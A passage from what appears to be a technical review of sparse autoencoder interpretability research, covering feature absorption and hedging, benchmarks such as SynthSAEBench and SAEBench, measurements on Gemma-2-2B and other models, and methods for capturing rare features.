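The best SAEs on the benchmark, Matryoshka SAEs, reached a mean F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most frequent features reached 0.974. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the probes an advantage by tuning each one's threshold to maximise its F1, whereas a latent counts as firing at any strength above zero. But they averaged the SAE scores over latents, so a feature with no latent doesn't lower the score. Partial absorption doesn't lower it either, because a latent that fires at 0.22 still counts as firing.

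The probes' success shows that the activations contain the information. Every feature in this data is a direction by construction, so the SAEs' shortfall here can't be explained by features that aren't really directions, which is a common defence of their poor results on language models. Good reconstruction did not guarantee good latents. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time, explained the most variance but had poor F1 scores, while the Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 scores but reconstructed poorly.

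A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. Chanin and colleagues had found the same trade-off in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, which is some evidence that the benchmark resembles SAEs trained on real models. Absorption would contribute to low recall at low L0, because training favors merging features when few latents can be active. But an SAE that fires fewer latents will tend to miss more features whether or not the features form a hierarchy, so the trade-off isn't specific to absorption.

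### How much of the gap is absorption

The F1 gap reflects both absorption and at least one other problem, hedging, in which a latent mixes in part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. An SAE with 4,096 latents for 16,384 features can't have a separate latent for most features, so hedging can affect many of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard hedging as part of what the benchmark should measure, and they don't report absorption separately. They also tested variations of the data, including deeper trees, but not a version without trees, which would have helped to separate absorption from hedging.

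The layout of the trees gives a rough idea of where absorption and hedging can arise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, assumes that an SAE of this width learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features, which are all in the trees. By a simple count, about 1,000 of these have children that are also in the top 4,096, so absorption is possible. About 1,700 have only children too rare to be in the top 4,096, which leads to hedging. The remaining 1,400 have no children. Mean F1 over all 4,096 latents could therefore be fairly high even if absorption were severe among the 1,000 or so features where it is possible.

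More recent results suggest that much of the gap is avoidable even at this width. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), a post by one of the benchmark's developers, describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, level with the probes, through a series of changes to the training and encoder, with only occasional human input. In a comment on the post, Bussmann reported an F1 of 0.989 from a different method, also found by Claude agents. This method sets active latents to zero if they don't contribute to the reconstruction, which removes about a third of them.

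Bussmann's F1 of 0.989 requires a mean recall of about 0.98, even with perfect precision. Removing active latents can't raise recall, so the SAE must have had at least that recall before the pruning. If every missed firing belonged to the 1,000 or so parents at risk of absorption, their average recall would still be around 0.91. Most of what the pruning fixed must therefore have been false alarms, not the missed firings that absorption produces.

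A latent in a narrow SAE can fire at the right times and still write a mixture of features into the reconstruction. The post also describes training a decoder with 4,096 columns on the true firings, which ruled out encoder errors. The average cosine similarity between its columns and the matching features was only about 0.87, compared with 0.78 for the best SAE in the original paper and 0.84 for Claude's.

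This result does not show that absorption is close to solved. Claude was optimising for this one dataset, and according to the post, some of the gain is probably overfitting to it. The developer had not been able to confirm any improvement on language models, where one of the main changes seemed to break at the setting that worked best on the benchmark.

The benchmark also doesn't measure how common absorption is in a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess how many features to include, how deep to make the trees and how strongly to correlate the features, because nobody knows these values for a language model. Different choices would give a different F1. To estimate how common absorption is, researchers have to study language models, where the true features are unknown and they have to rely on indirect metrics.

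Some of those metrics do badly when checked against known features. Chanin built a perfect SAE by hand from the true features of SynthSAEBench and scored it on Spurious Correlation Removal, a standard test of whether ablating the right latents removes a bias from a classifier. It scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin left the standard absorption metric out of this audit, saying that it diagnoses one specific failure and isn't meant to measure overall quality.

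## Measurements of absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in language models with a first-letter task, in which a word's spelling determines the correct label. The task is harder for a language model than for a person because the model receives a common word like "dog" as a single token, not as three letters, and has to learn the spelling during training. Gemma-2-2B reliably names the first letter of tokens of any length, although it spells out whole words less accurately as they get longer.

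### The first-letter task

The test uses every token in the model's vocabulary that consists only of English letters, with or without a leading space. Each token follows a few solved examples in a prompt. One prompt pairs "tartan" with T and "mirth" with M, then ends with "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with D. Chanin and colleagues record the activation at the token "dog", which comes just before the request for its first letter. They train one linear probe per letter on 80% of the tokens and test the probes and the SAEs on the other 20%.

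Most of the SAEs come from Gemma Scope. They cover all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B at two widths, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with several values of L0 for each. All of them take as input the residual stream, the running activation that every layer adds to.

For each letter, the obvious candidate for the main latent is the one whose encoder row is most similar to the probe. Usually one latent, or at most a couple, is clearly more similar than the rest. Choosing the single latent that works best as a classifier instead gives nearly identical results, so a poor score is unlikely to come from choosing the wrong latent.

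No SAE matched the probes. By F1, the latents came closest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these as the best settings, because the best L0 differs between letters. For a rare letter like Z, the best L0 was the lowest available.

### The "short" example in full

The SAE in the "short" example is applied to layer 3. Its main latent for S, number 6510, has an F1 of 0.81, which would correspond to a recall of about 68% if its precision were perfect. In a sample prompt full of S words, latent 6510 fires on all of them except "short", where the "short" latent, number 1085, fires instead.

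The decoder column of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510, the main S latent. But on "short", latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly as latent 6510 (presumably compared with that latent's usual activation on S words, since it does not activate here). A latent adds to the reconstruction along a direction in proportion to its activation multiplied by this similarity, so latent 1085 supplies about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 normally would.

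To test whether this matters to the model, Chanin and colleagues ablated each latent in turn and measured the change in

m = (logit of the correct letter) − (average logit of the other 25 letters)

A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token, before the model converts the scores to probabilities. Ablating latent 1085 lowered m by more than 6, while no other latent lowered it by as much as 0.5. A drop of 6 cuts the probability of S relative to a typical wrong letter by a factor of about 400. The effect came from the latent's S direction, since it disappeared when that direction was removed first.

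Gaps like the one at "short" could make it harder to control a model through its latents. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by setting the main latent for the true letter to zero and the main latent for a random other letter to its usual strength. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, this substantially replaced the letter on average, but the answer changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because zeroing a latent that is already inactive removes nothing. They did not check whether the unaffected tokens were the absorbed ones.

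### The original absorption rate

One example says nothing about how common absorption is. Chanin and colleagues turned the steps of the case study into a procedure that runs on every letter:

1. **Find the main latents.** Train a classifier on the best single latent for the letter, then on the best two, and so on. Each added latent counts as another main latent if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. This keeps ordinary feature splitting from counting as absorption.
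2. **Collect the misses.** These are tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If a letter has more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. **Estimate the effect of ablating each latent** on each of these tokens. The procedure uses integrated gradients, an approximation that avoids rerunning the model once per latent.
4. **Decide whether the token is absorbed.** It is if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the second-largest.
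5. **Divide** the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly.

Suppose the probe correctly finds 1,000 words starting with S, the main latents don't activate on 150 of them, and 60 of those 150 pass the fourth step. The absorption rate is 6%, but the main latents miss 15% of the words. The other 90 misses are just as bad for anyone relying on the latents. They may have another cause or be a kind of absorption that the procedure doesn't detect.

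The thresholds come from manual inspection, but Chanin and colleagues report that the results mostly don't depend on them. For the letter L, adding the second latent raises F1 by about 0.08 and each later one raises it by less than 0.01, so any cut-off between 0.01 and 0.05 separates the second latent well from the later ones. The similarity threshold is only a quick filter, since most absorbing latents have a similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. For the lead in ablation effect, they say that any threshold from 0.5 to 3.0 would work as well as 1.0. However, the F1 threshold draws a somewhat arbitrary line between splitting and absorption. A narrow latent that raises F1 by 0.02 is not a main latent, so the tokens it covers can count as absorbed even if its label makes the split obvious.

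Otherwise the procedure tends to undercount absorption. It misses partial absorption because it excludes any token on which a main latent fires, even weakly. It also misses cases where two latents share the missing direction, because neither has a clear lead. Chanin and colleagues wanted to establish that absorption exists in real SAEs, and for that purpose missing some cases is better than including doubtful ones.

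The procedure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. At around layer 18, the model's attention copies the first letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. After that, ablating a latent at the word's position barely affects the answer, so the procedure would find no absorption even if it were present.

### How SAEBench changed the metric

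*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for comparing SAEs, replaced the ablation step with arithmetic on the probe direction. This version, which Chanin helped to implement, works at every layer, doesn't need the model to answer a question, and can detect both partial absorption and absorption shared between latents. Karvonen and colleagues had examined examples by hand and found that in some SAEs, most cases were of these two kinds, which suggests that the original procedure can undercount absorption badly.

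For one token, let p be the probe direction and a the activation, both at the word's position. Each firing latent contributes some amount of p to the reconstruction, namely its strength times the cosine between its decoder column and p. Let M be the total contribution of the main latents and A the total from all other latents with a positive contribution. If the probe classifies the token correctly and M is less than a·p, the amount of p in the activation itself, then

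absorption score = A / (A + M)

In all other cases the score is 0. The result for a letter is the average over the tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

The table shows the token "short" in both versions. The numbers are made up, but the first row follows the real case. In that row, the main latent would normally contribute 6 and the activation contains 7.

| What fires on "short" | M | A | Original procedure | SAEBench score |
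|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main latent silent, "short" latent contributes 6 | 0 | 6 | absorbed | 1 |
| Main latent contributes 1.2, "short" latent 4.8 | 1.2 | 4.8 | not absorbed | 0.8 |
| Main latent silent, two latents contribute 3 each | 0 | 6 | not absorbed | 1 |
| Main latent contributes 6, many unrelated latents contribute 1 in total | 6 | 1 | not absorbed | 0.14 |

The second and third rows show the improvement. In the third row, the two latents would have similar ablation effects, so neither would clearly rank first under the original procedure.

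The fourth row has a small positive score even though nothing has been absorbed. Dozens of latents fire on a typical token, and in a crowded space some of their columns will overlap slightly with the probe by chance. The formula adds up only the positive overlaps. Karvonen and colleagues define optional thresholds that could filter out such latents, but their published settings effectively disable all of these thresholds. A small positive score is therefore weak evidence of absorption.

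The formula also gives a score of 1 whenever the main latents are inactive and other latents contribute even slightly. It doesn't measure whether those other latents make up for the missing contribution, which is half of the definition of absorption.

Papers that use SAEBench usually report both an absorption fraction, which includes partial cases, and a full absorption score. The two measures can rank SAEs in opposite orders. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) tested SAEs on a copy of Gemma-2-2B with half the weights in its main matrices set to zero. At layer 12, a Gemma Scope SAE had an absorption fraction of 10.6% and a full absorption score of 10.2%, while an SAE trained from scratch on the compressed model had a fraction of 35.5% and a full score of 0.1%. This may be because the new SAE's main latents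 nearly always fire but supply only part of the letter's direction.

Absorption scores can be misread easily. A lower score means less absorption, which is better, but the plots in *SAEBench* show 1 minus the score so that higher is better. Gupte and colleagues also describe higher absorption scores as better, although they print the unreversed numbers.

### Width and L0

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. They present the rates as plots and don't state averages in the text, but the plots show more absorption in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. They saw no obvious pattern by layer up to layer 17, and rates varied widely between letters.

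Both trends fit the theory, since a lower L0 means that fewer latents fire per token on average, and a wider SAE has room for more single-word latents that can absorb a letter feature.

Karvonen and colleagues found the same trends with their own metric and a more controlled set of SAEs. They trained over 200 SAEs on the same data in the same order, with seven designs, widths from 4,000 to 65,000, and L0 values from 20 to about 1,000. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, absorption rose with width for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and fell as L0 rose. Absorption also rose with width in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

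A wider SAE reconstructs activations better, and its latents score better on automated interpretability tests, which check whether a description of a latent predicts where it fires. But its general latents miss more of the cases they should cover, so scaling up does not fix absorption.

Raising L0 doesn't solve the problem either, because the main latents become less specific. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports that at an L0 of 640, the main latent for a letter fires on at least half of the tokens for about nine different letters. Such a latent for S would rarely miss an S word, but it would be nearly useless for telling S words from others. Absorption metrics don't penalise this, since they are computed only on tokens that start with the letter in question.

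### How high the rates are

The most detailed published numbers come from a paper about something else. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, studied how removing weights from a model affects existing SAEs, and ran SAEBench on the intact models as a baseline:

| Model and layers | Absorption fraction | Full absorption score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layers 0–8 | 6.7% | 3.5% |
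| Gemma-2-2B, layers 9–17 | 6.7% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layers 18–25 | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, all layers | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, all tested layers | 10.0% | 6.5% |
| Mistral-7B, three layers | 42.9% | 41.5% |

About one first-letter case in thirteen is fully absorbed in a typical Gemma Scope SAE, but the rate varies widely by layer. The full score is 1.3% at layer 6 and 19.3% at layer 24, and even neighbouring layers can differ several-fold, with 12.5% at layer 13 and 2.9% at layer 14. The paper doesn't give the width or L0 of the SAEs, so some of these differences may come from L0 rather than the layers themselves. Rates vary about as much between letters as between layers. In the 2025 study of the compressed model, the standard deviation across letters was 10.2 percentage points, the same size as the average. An auditor therefore can't assume that an SAE's average rate applies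 to the one latent they care about.

Mistral-7B's absorption rate is more than five times Gemma's, but this doesn't show that Mistral's features are more prone to absorption. The two models' SAEs come from different developers, and differences in training could easily account for the gap. The comparison also covers only three layers.

The high scores in Gemma-2-2B's last layers are new, because the original procedure can't measure absorption there. Their meaning is less clear. By layer 18 the model has already copied the first letter elsewhere, so these scores describe leftover information that no longer affects the answer. They matter more for reading latents to find out what a token is about than for explaining the model's output.

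In the table, the full score is higher than the fraction in the last group of layers. At layer 0 it is more than twice as high (3.2% against 1.3%). If full absorption means that the main latents are inactive, the published formula shouldn't allow this, because every fully absorbed token would also add 1 to the fraction. The software seems to compute at least one of the two numbers differently from the formula. Comparisons within a study should still be safe, but SAEBench scores are not interchangeable with rates from the original procedure.

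A low absorption score doesn't prove that an SAE is good. In the same paper, Gupte and colleagues zeroed the smallest half of Gemma's weights without changing the SAEs, and the absorption fraction at layer 25 fell from 17.2% to 7.6%. But the SAE then explained only 72% of the variance in the activations, down from 86%, and it did much worse on a test of whether its latents keep concepts separate.

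*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports a much higher figure, with absorption on 35% of a letter's tokens in one setting, but it uses a looser definition. The children of a letter are two-letter prefixes, such as "st" for S, and a latent can count as a child's latent if at least half of the tokens it fires on start with the letter. This method needs only labels and a record of which latents fire, so it avoids probe errors, but it also lacks evidence that the second latent carries the letter's direction.

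### Other language models

Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on the early layers of two smaller models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. They used the L1 penalty for both models and trained additional TopK SAEs on Llama. Absorption appeared in all three groups of SAEs, so it is unlikely to be specific to Gemma, to JumpReLU or to how Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope.

These checks are good evidence that absorption occurs elsewhere, but weaker evidence of how much. They involve few SAEs and small models, and the test depends on the model's ability to spell. SAEBench's software includes a warning that its version of the test is reliable only for models with at least 2 billion parameters, and both models here are smaller than that. Gupte and colleagues left out Pythia-70m, a very small open model, because it has too few detectable first-letter features. Karvonen and colleagues saw quite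 different patterns in Pythia-160m than in Gemma.

### Does the result generalise beyond spelling?

Almost all the measurements above concern first letters. That choice made sense for a first demonstration, but the task has become the standard measure. *Tree SAE* (2026) and other work from that year still use it, and *Tree SAE* even keeps the original paper's 0.03 threshold. Safety audits look for other concepts, so it matters whether the absorption rates carry over to them.

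Spelling may be an unusually bad case for absorption. The word "short" always starts with S, whereas semantic hierarchies have exceptions. A pig is a mammal, for example, but the "pig" in "pig iron" is not, and such exceptions should limit absorption. SAEs also learn many latents that respond to a single word, and these are well suited to absorbing first-letter features because a word determines its first letter. Most of the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues found were roughly of this type.

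In online discussion of the paper, members of the team said they had also seen more general latents absorb letters, but less often. One such latent responded to "assistance" and weakly to "help", and had absorbed both A and H. They suspected that absorption is simply easiest to find in latents tied to one word, and expected it wherever a common feature accompanies rarer ones. For example, a latent for nouns might fail to activate on "dogs" and "cats". They said this would need to be tested.

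Absorption is unlikely to be limited to first letters, since neither the proof nor the experiments on artificial data depend on spelling. Karvonen and colleagues also expect it for pairs like "India" and "Asia" or "red" and "colour". But the theory gives no reason to expect the same rate for other concepts, because the rate depends on how strict the hierarchy is, how often each child concept occurs and which child concepts have their own latents, all of which vary.

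Even for spelling, the published rates don't measure how often absorption would occur in ordinary text, because the test counts each vocabulary token once. "And" therefore has the same weight as a word that appears once in a million. If common words are more likely to have latents that absorb their first letters, the share of absorbed words in running text would be higher than the reported rate.

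Few studies have directly tested for absorption in concepts other than first letters. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of related concepts in GPT-2, mainly to compare a new design with standard SAEs. There seem to be no published absorption rates for multilingual concepts or for safety-related concepts such as deception or harmful requests.

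The SAEBench metric could in principle produce such rates, because it requires only a good probe, not a question that the model can answer in one token. Labeling the passages is harder. If a "deception" latent does not activate on a passage, someone has to decide whether the passage is deceptive before counting this as a miss, and the probe has to classify the same passages correctly.

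## How a broad latent can take in a rare specific feature

Absorption requires the child feature to have its own latent. A child without one is instead subject to hedging, in which a broad latent takes in part of the child's direction. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues used artificial data to study how hedging happens and examined how much of it occurs in SAEs for language models.

### One latent for two features

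The simplest case is an SAE with a single latent. Chanin and colleagues trained one on two orthogonal features, each of strength 1. The parent f₁ occurred on 25% of inputs, and the child f₂ occurred on 5%, always together with the parent. The same rates produced absorption in the four-feature experiment, where the child had its own latent.

Here, the single latent learned mostly the parent's direction, plus about a quarter as much of the child's. The mixture was roughly the same in the encoder row and the decoder column.

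A short calculation, which is not in the paper, reproduces that quarter. Suppose the row and the column are the same direction of length 1, tilted from f₁ towards f₂ by an angle θ. The average squared error is lowest at θ ≈ 13°:

| Input | Share of inputs | Error with no tilt | Error at 13° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 20% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1 | 0.55 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.050 | 0.038 |

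At this angle, the latent contains 0.24 times as much of the child's direction as of the parent's. A small tilt θ (in radians) adds an error of about θ² when only the parent is present and removes about 2θ when both are present. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average error, however rare the child is.

The best tilt depends on c, the share of the parent's occurrences that include the child:

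tan 2θ = 2c / (1 − c)

If the child accompanies its parent three times out of four, the best direction is 40° away from the parent's, almost halfway between the two. If the child accompanies its parent once in a thousand times, the best direction tilts only about 0.001 radians from the parent's, and the child's presence makes the latent fire about 0.1% more strongly. So a broad latent takes in part of a very rare child, but far too little for anyone to detect the child from it.

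### Why a stronger L1 penalty does not help

Under a strict hierarchy, penalising activity more heavily doesn't discourage mixing, because the child never occurs without the parent, so the mixed latent fires on exactly the same inputs as a clean one. In the calculation above, the tilt raises the latent's average strength only from 0.250 to 0.255. With λ at 0.1, that adds 0.0005 to the penalty and reduces the error by 0.012. λ would have to reach 2 before the clean direction became the better one, and at that value firing the latent on the parent alone increases the penalty by more than it reduces the error.

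Chanin and colleagues next let the child feature, f₂, occur without its parent, f₁. It appeared on 20% of inputs with f₁ and 10% of inputs without it. A mixed latent now also fires when f₂ occurs alone, which increases the L1 penalty. The SAE still hedged with an L1 coefficient of 0.001, but it learned the clean parent direction with a coefficient of 0.1.

They then made f₂ less common with f₁ (10%) than without it (20%). The latent took in a negative component of f₂, and a stronger penalty again had no effect, because a negative component does not cause extra firings. In both cases, an SAE with two latents recovered the features correctly.

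A feature with no latent of its own still affects the decoder, even if it occurs independently of the parent. When f₂ occurred independently on 20% of inputs, the single latent did not contain f₂, but the decoder's constant c contained it at a strength of 0.2. The constant contributes to every reconstruction, so it behaves like a parent that is always present.

### How hedging differs from absorption

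For a parent and a strict child, the two failures compare as follows:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Child's latent | exists | does not exist |
| Part of the loss responsible | sparsity | reconstruction error |
| Parent's latent when the child is present | silent or too weak | slightly too strong |
| Encoder and decoder | differ | change in the same way |
| Effect of a wider SAE | more absorption | less hedging |
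| Relation between the features | hierarchy | any correlation |

A narrower SAE has fewer specific latents that can absorb a general feature, but it also leaves more features without their own latent and mixes them into the latents it has. Matryoshka SAEs have this trade-off because their inner subsets are narrow SAEs.

A low L0 can produce hedging even when the SAE has enough latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used artificial data with 50 features, 11 of them present on an average input, and trained an SAE that could fire only 5 latents. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features with the same limit. The mixing affected every latent in the trained SAE and was hard to undo. When they started an SAE with an L0 of 2 and gradually raised the L0 to the correct 11, many latents were still wrong at the end.

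The measures they used pointed to an L0 of around 200 for Gemma-2-2B, but a quick search of open SAEs showed that values below 100 were very common, even for large models. From this they conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0.

### Hedging degree

Nobody knows which features of a language model lack a latent, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging by adding latents. If an existing latent contains part of a missing feature, then giving that feature its own latent should remove that part from the existing one. Their measure, hedging degree, works like this:

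1. Train an SAE, then make a copy with 64 extra latents.
2. Continue training the original and the copy on the same text.
3. For each of the old latents, take the difference between its decoder columns in the two SAEs, with every column scaled to length 1.
4. Measure how much of this difference lies in the space spanned by the 64 new columns.
5. Subtract the same quantity for 64 random directions, and average over the old latents.

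A positive value means the old latents changed along the new latents' directions more than chance would explain. The measure uses decoder columns because a new child latent that absorbs a parent changes the parent's encoder row but not its decoder column.

Chanin and colleagues tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Hedging degree was far higher in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as width increased but was still above zero at 65,536 latents. L0 had a much smaller effect than width, although BatchTopK SAEs hedged more when L0 was very low. BatchTopK SAEs also hedged more than SAEs with an L1 penalty, which fits the artificial case where the penalty discouraged latents from mixing positively correlated features.

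In one example, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192, and the new latent came to fire on stylesheets in the code of web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an attribute that web pages use when linking to stylesheets and other files. The old latent had apparently been covering both the general concept of "rel" and part of the more specific concept of stylesheets.

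The decline with width is less reassuring than it looks. An SAE tends to learn common features first, so the 64 latents added to a wide SAE probably represent rarer features than the 64 added to a narrow one. Rarer features produce a smaller tilt, according to the formula, so hedging degree could approach zero while many rare features still had no latent. Hedging degree also rises with the number of latents the test adds, up to about 250, so it is only useful for comparing SAEs tested in the same way.

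### Collapse of a family into one direction

Hedging adds a little of a missing feature to a latent that already represents something else. Zhang and colleagues study a more drastic collapse in HiPACE, in which one parent latent replaces the latents of all its children. With k children present, the loss is λk for one latent per child and λ + α²k for the parent latent alone, so the parent latent alone gives a lower loss once λ exceeds the threshold λc = α²k/(k − 1).

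With α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 for two children and about 0.33 for four. A λ of 0.4 lies between these values, so the preferred arrangement depends on how many children are present:

| Children present | Loss with a latent per child | Loss with a parent latent only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The collapse reduces the total penalty more when more children are present, because a single λ replaces more penalties. But if only one child is present, using the parent latent never gives a lower loss, because both arrangements fire one latent and only the child's own latent has no error. This limits how far the theory applies to language models, where many families may rarely have two children present at once. For example, a token for "apple" is not usually also a token for "banana" and "pear".

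Rarity also has no special role in the theory, because a child's frequency affects the threshold only by changing how many children are present together. Whenever a rare child whose siblings are common appears, the same comparison applies to it as to them. In hedging, however, the amount mixed in depends directly on how often the child appears with its parent.

Zhang and colleagues list three meanings that "absorption" has taken on:

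- **Structural absorption:** the SAE has a latent for the shared direction of a family, in place of latents for its members.
- **A missed firing:** a child's latent does not fire on an input where the child is present.
- **Skipped cases:** a latent fires on some cases of its concept but not on others, which is what *A is for Absorption* measures.

Their threshold predicts only structural absorption. An SAE can contain both a parent latent and latents for what is distinctive about each child, so knowing which latents exist is not enough to predict which ones fire on a given input. Zhang and colleagues describe the skipped cases as failures of a child's latent, but in the original definition the parent's latent fails to fire.

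### Tests on Pythia-160m

The threshold predicted the switch well on artificial data, except in trained SAEs with families of 16 children. The evidence from a real model is more mixed.

Zhang and colleagues preregistered a test on Pythia-160m, fixing the procedure and the criterion for success in advance. They took 50 families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and estimated a threshold for each family. They then recorded which latent fired most strongly for each word. A family's absorption score was the share of its words that had the family's most common top latent. They expected families with higher thresholds to be harder to collapse and so to have lower scores. A correlation of −0.6 or lower between threshold and score would count as success.

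The correlation was +0.41, the opposite sign from the one predicted. The same test on a different component of the network gave +0.12 for Pythia-160m and +0.49 for the larger Pythia-410m.

Family size explains much of the failure. A latent is more likely to come top by chance in a family of four words than in a family of ten, so small families get higher scores. Small families also got higher estimated thresholds, because Zhang and colleagues used the total number of children in place of k, the number present together. After they subtracted the chance level, the correlations were close to zero. The corrected result is not evidence for or against the theory.

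They then developed a different measure, which compares how well the SAE's decoder columns match a family's shared direction with how well they match its individual members. After controlling for family size, this measure correlated with the predicted ordering at −0.68 in layer 6 and −0.93 in layer 11. They then fixed the measure and tested it on new families, where the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. Randomly assembled families did not reproduce these correlations.

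The result on new families is evidence of a pattern in the decoder, but less clearly of the threshold. With family size held constant, the estimated threshold varies only with how much the children differ from one another. The correlations therefore show roughly that families with more distinct members have decoder columns that favour the members over the shared direction, which other accounts of how SAEs learn might also predict. The measure also differs between the two layers, and the layer 6 version did not beat the random families when applied to layer 11.

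Zhang and colleagues argue that hedging does not explain their results, because the encoder rows and decoder columns of the relevant latents agree, with a median cosine of 0.94. This argument fails because they describe hedging as a mismatch between encoder and decoder, whereas Chanin and colleagues found that hedging changes both in the same way. In the single-latent SAE, it left the row and the column almost identical, so close agreement would be expected from a hedged latent. Zhang and colleagues also repeated their correlations while controlling for the mismatch, but this check has the same flaw.

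Measuring hedging degree would be a more direct test. If adding latents for the missing family members changed the existing latents along the new latents' directions, hedging would be part of the explanation.

### Rare features that get no usable latent

Hedging leaves only a trace of a very rare feature in any one latent, so for most purposes the SAE doesn't represent the feature. Rare features in particular go missing for two reasons.

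One reason a rare feature may not get its own latent is that latents are limited, and giving one to a common feature lowers the loss more. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) explains this for features that are either fully present or absent. A feature with no latent adds an error of 1 whenever it occurs, while a feature with a latent adds only the penalty λ. A latent for a feature with frequency p therefore lowers the average loss by p(1 − λ), so the best use of N latents is to cover the N most frequent features.

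Real SAEs may cover far fewer features. Some features, such as the days of the week, are manifolds, which occupy a curved or extended region instead of a single direction. An SAE can keep lowering its error by assigning more latents to a common manifold. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The simulation assumes that the error on the manifold falls very slowly as latents are added, so it shows how far the number of latents could exceed the number of features found, but it doesn't measure that gap in a particular model.

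In any case, capturing rare features through width alone would require a very large SAE. Templeton and colleagues found latents for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco but none for smaller things like individual coffee shops. They suggested that an SAE might need about a billion latents to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

The other reason is that an SAE learns rare features slowly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average training signal for a feature's decoder column is proportional to the feature's frequency. With plain gradient descent, a feature that is 1,000 times rarer takes at least 1,000 times as long to reach the same accuracy. Adam, the optimiser that most SAE training uses, reduces this factor, but in the paper's idealised analysis it is still at least the square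 root of 1,000, or about 30. This may be why the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained missed most rare features even with enough latents for all of them.

Clear examples from trained SAEs are harder to find, since a missing latent leaves nothing to inspect. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives one from image models, using bird photographs with labelled attributes. The best-matching latent for "purple underparts" retrieved four images, none of which showed a bird with that attribute. The paper attributes this to how few such birds are in the data, but does not test that explanation by adding more.

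### Training on the rare material

If rare features don't get their own latents because they are rare in the training text, an obvious remedy is to change the text. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) did this in *Decoding Dark Matter* to train what they called specialised SAEs. They started with a small sample of text about a subject, searched a large general corpus for similar passages, and continued training an existing SAE on the results. For physics, they used a sample of about 9,000 tokens to find 13.9 million tokens of related text.

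Searching for passages by meaning worked better than searching by keyword, which did much worse when the SAE was tested on physics text in a different format.

They also tried a tilted loss, which replaces the average loss over a batch of N examples with

(1/t) log[(e^(tL₁) + e^(tL₂) + … + e^(tL_N)) / N]

where Lᵢ is the ordinary loss on example i. When t is close to zero this is the average, and as t grows it approaches the largest loss in the batch. The SAE can then no longer keep its loss low by doing well on common material and ignoring the examples it reconstructs worst. In a small test model, this lowered the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error.

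The specialised SAEs covered more rare physics terms than an SAE trained further on general text, and the tilted loss increased this coverage. A term counts as covered if it is among the ten output tokens that some latent promotes most, but this doesn't show that any latent fires reliably when the concept appears.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether their SAEs helped to remove gender bias from a classifier. The classifier learned to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. They removed latents that carried gender and measured accuracy on the worst-served of the four combinations of gender and profession:

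| | General SAE | Specialised SAE |
|---|---|---|
| After removing latents | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| After also retraining the classifier | 89.0% | 89.5% |

The original classifier scored 24.4%. Specialisation helped a great deal before retraining but hardly at all afterwards. Gender is a common concept in general text, so the experiment tests whether the SAE suits the domain and provides only weak evidence about rare features.

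Continued training can also make an SAE worse on general text. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on general text and then on debates at the United Nations. The variance it explained reached 85% on the debates but fell from 72% to 52% on general text.

Their alternative, SAE Boost, leaves the original SAE unchanged and trains a small second one to predict its reconstruction error on the new material. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two. With 1,024 extra latents, of which about five fire on an average token, the explained variance rose in all three domains:

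| Domain | Original SAE | With SAE Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57% | 72% |
| Russian text | 46% | 73% |
| UN debates | 69% | 77% |

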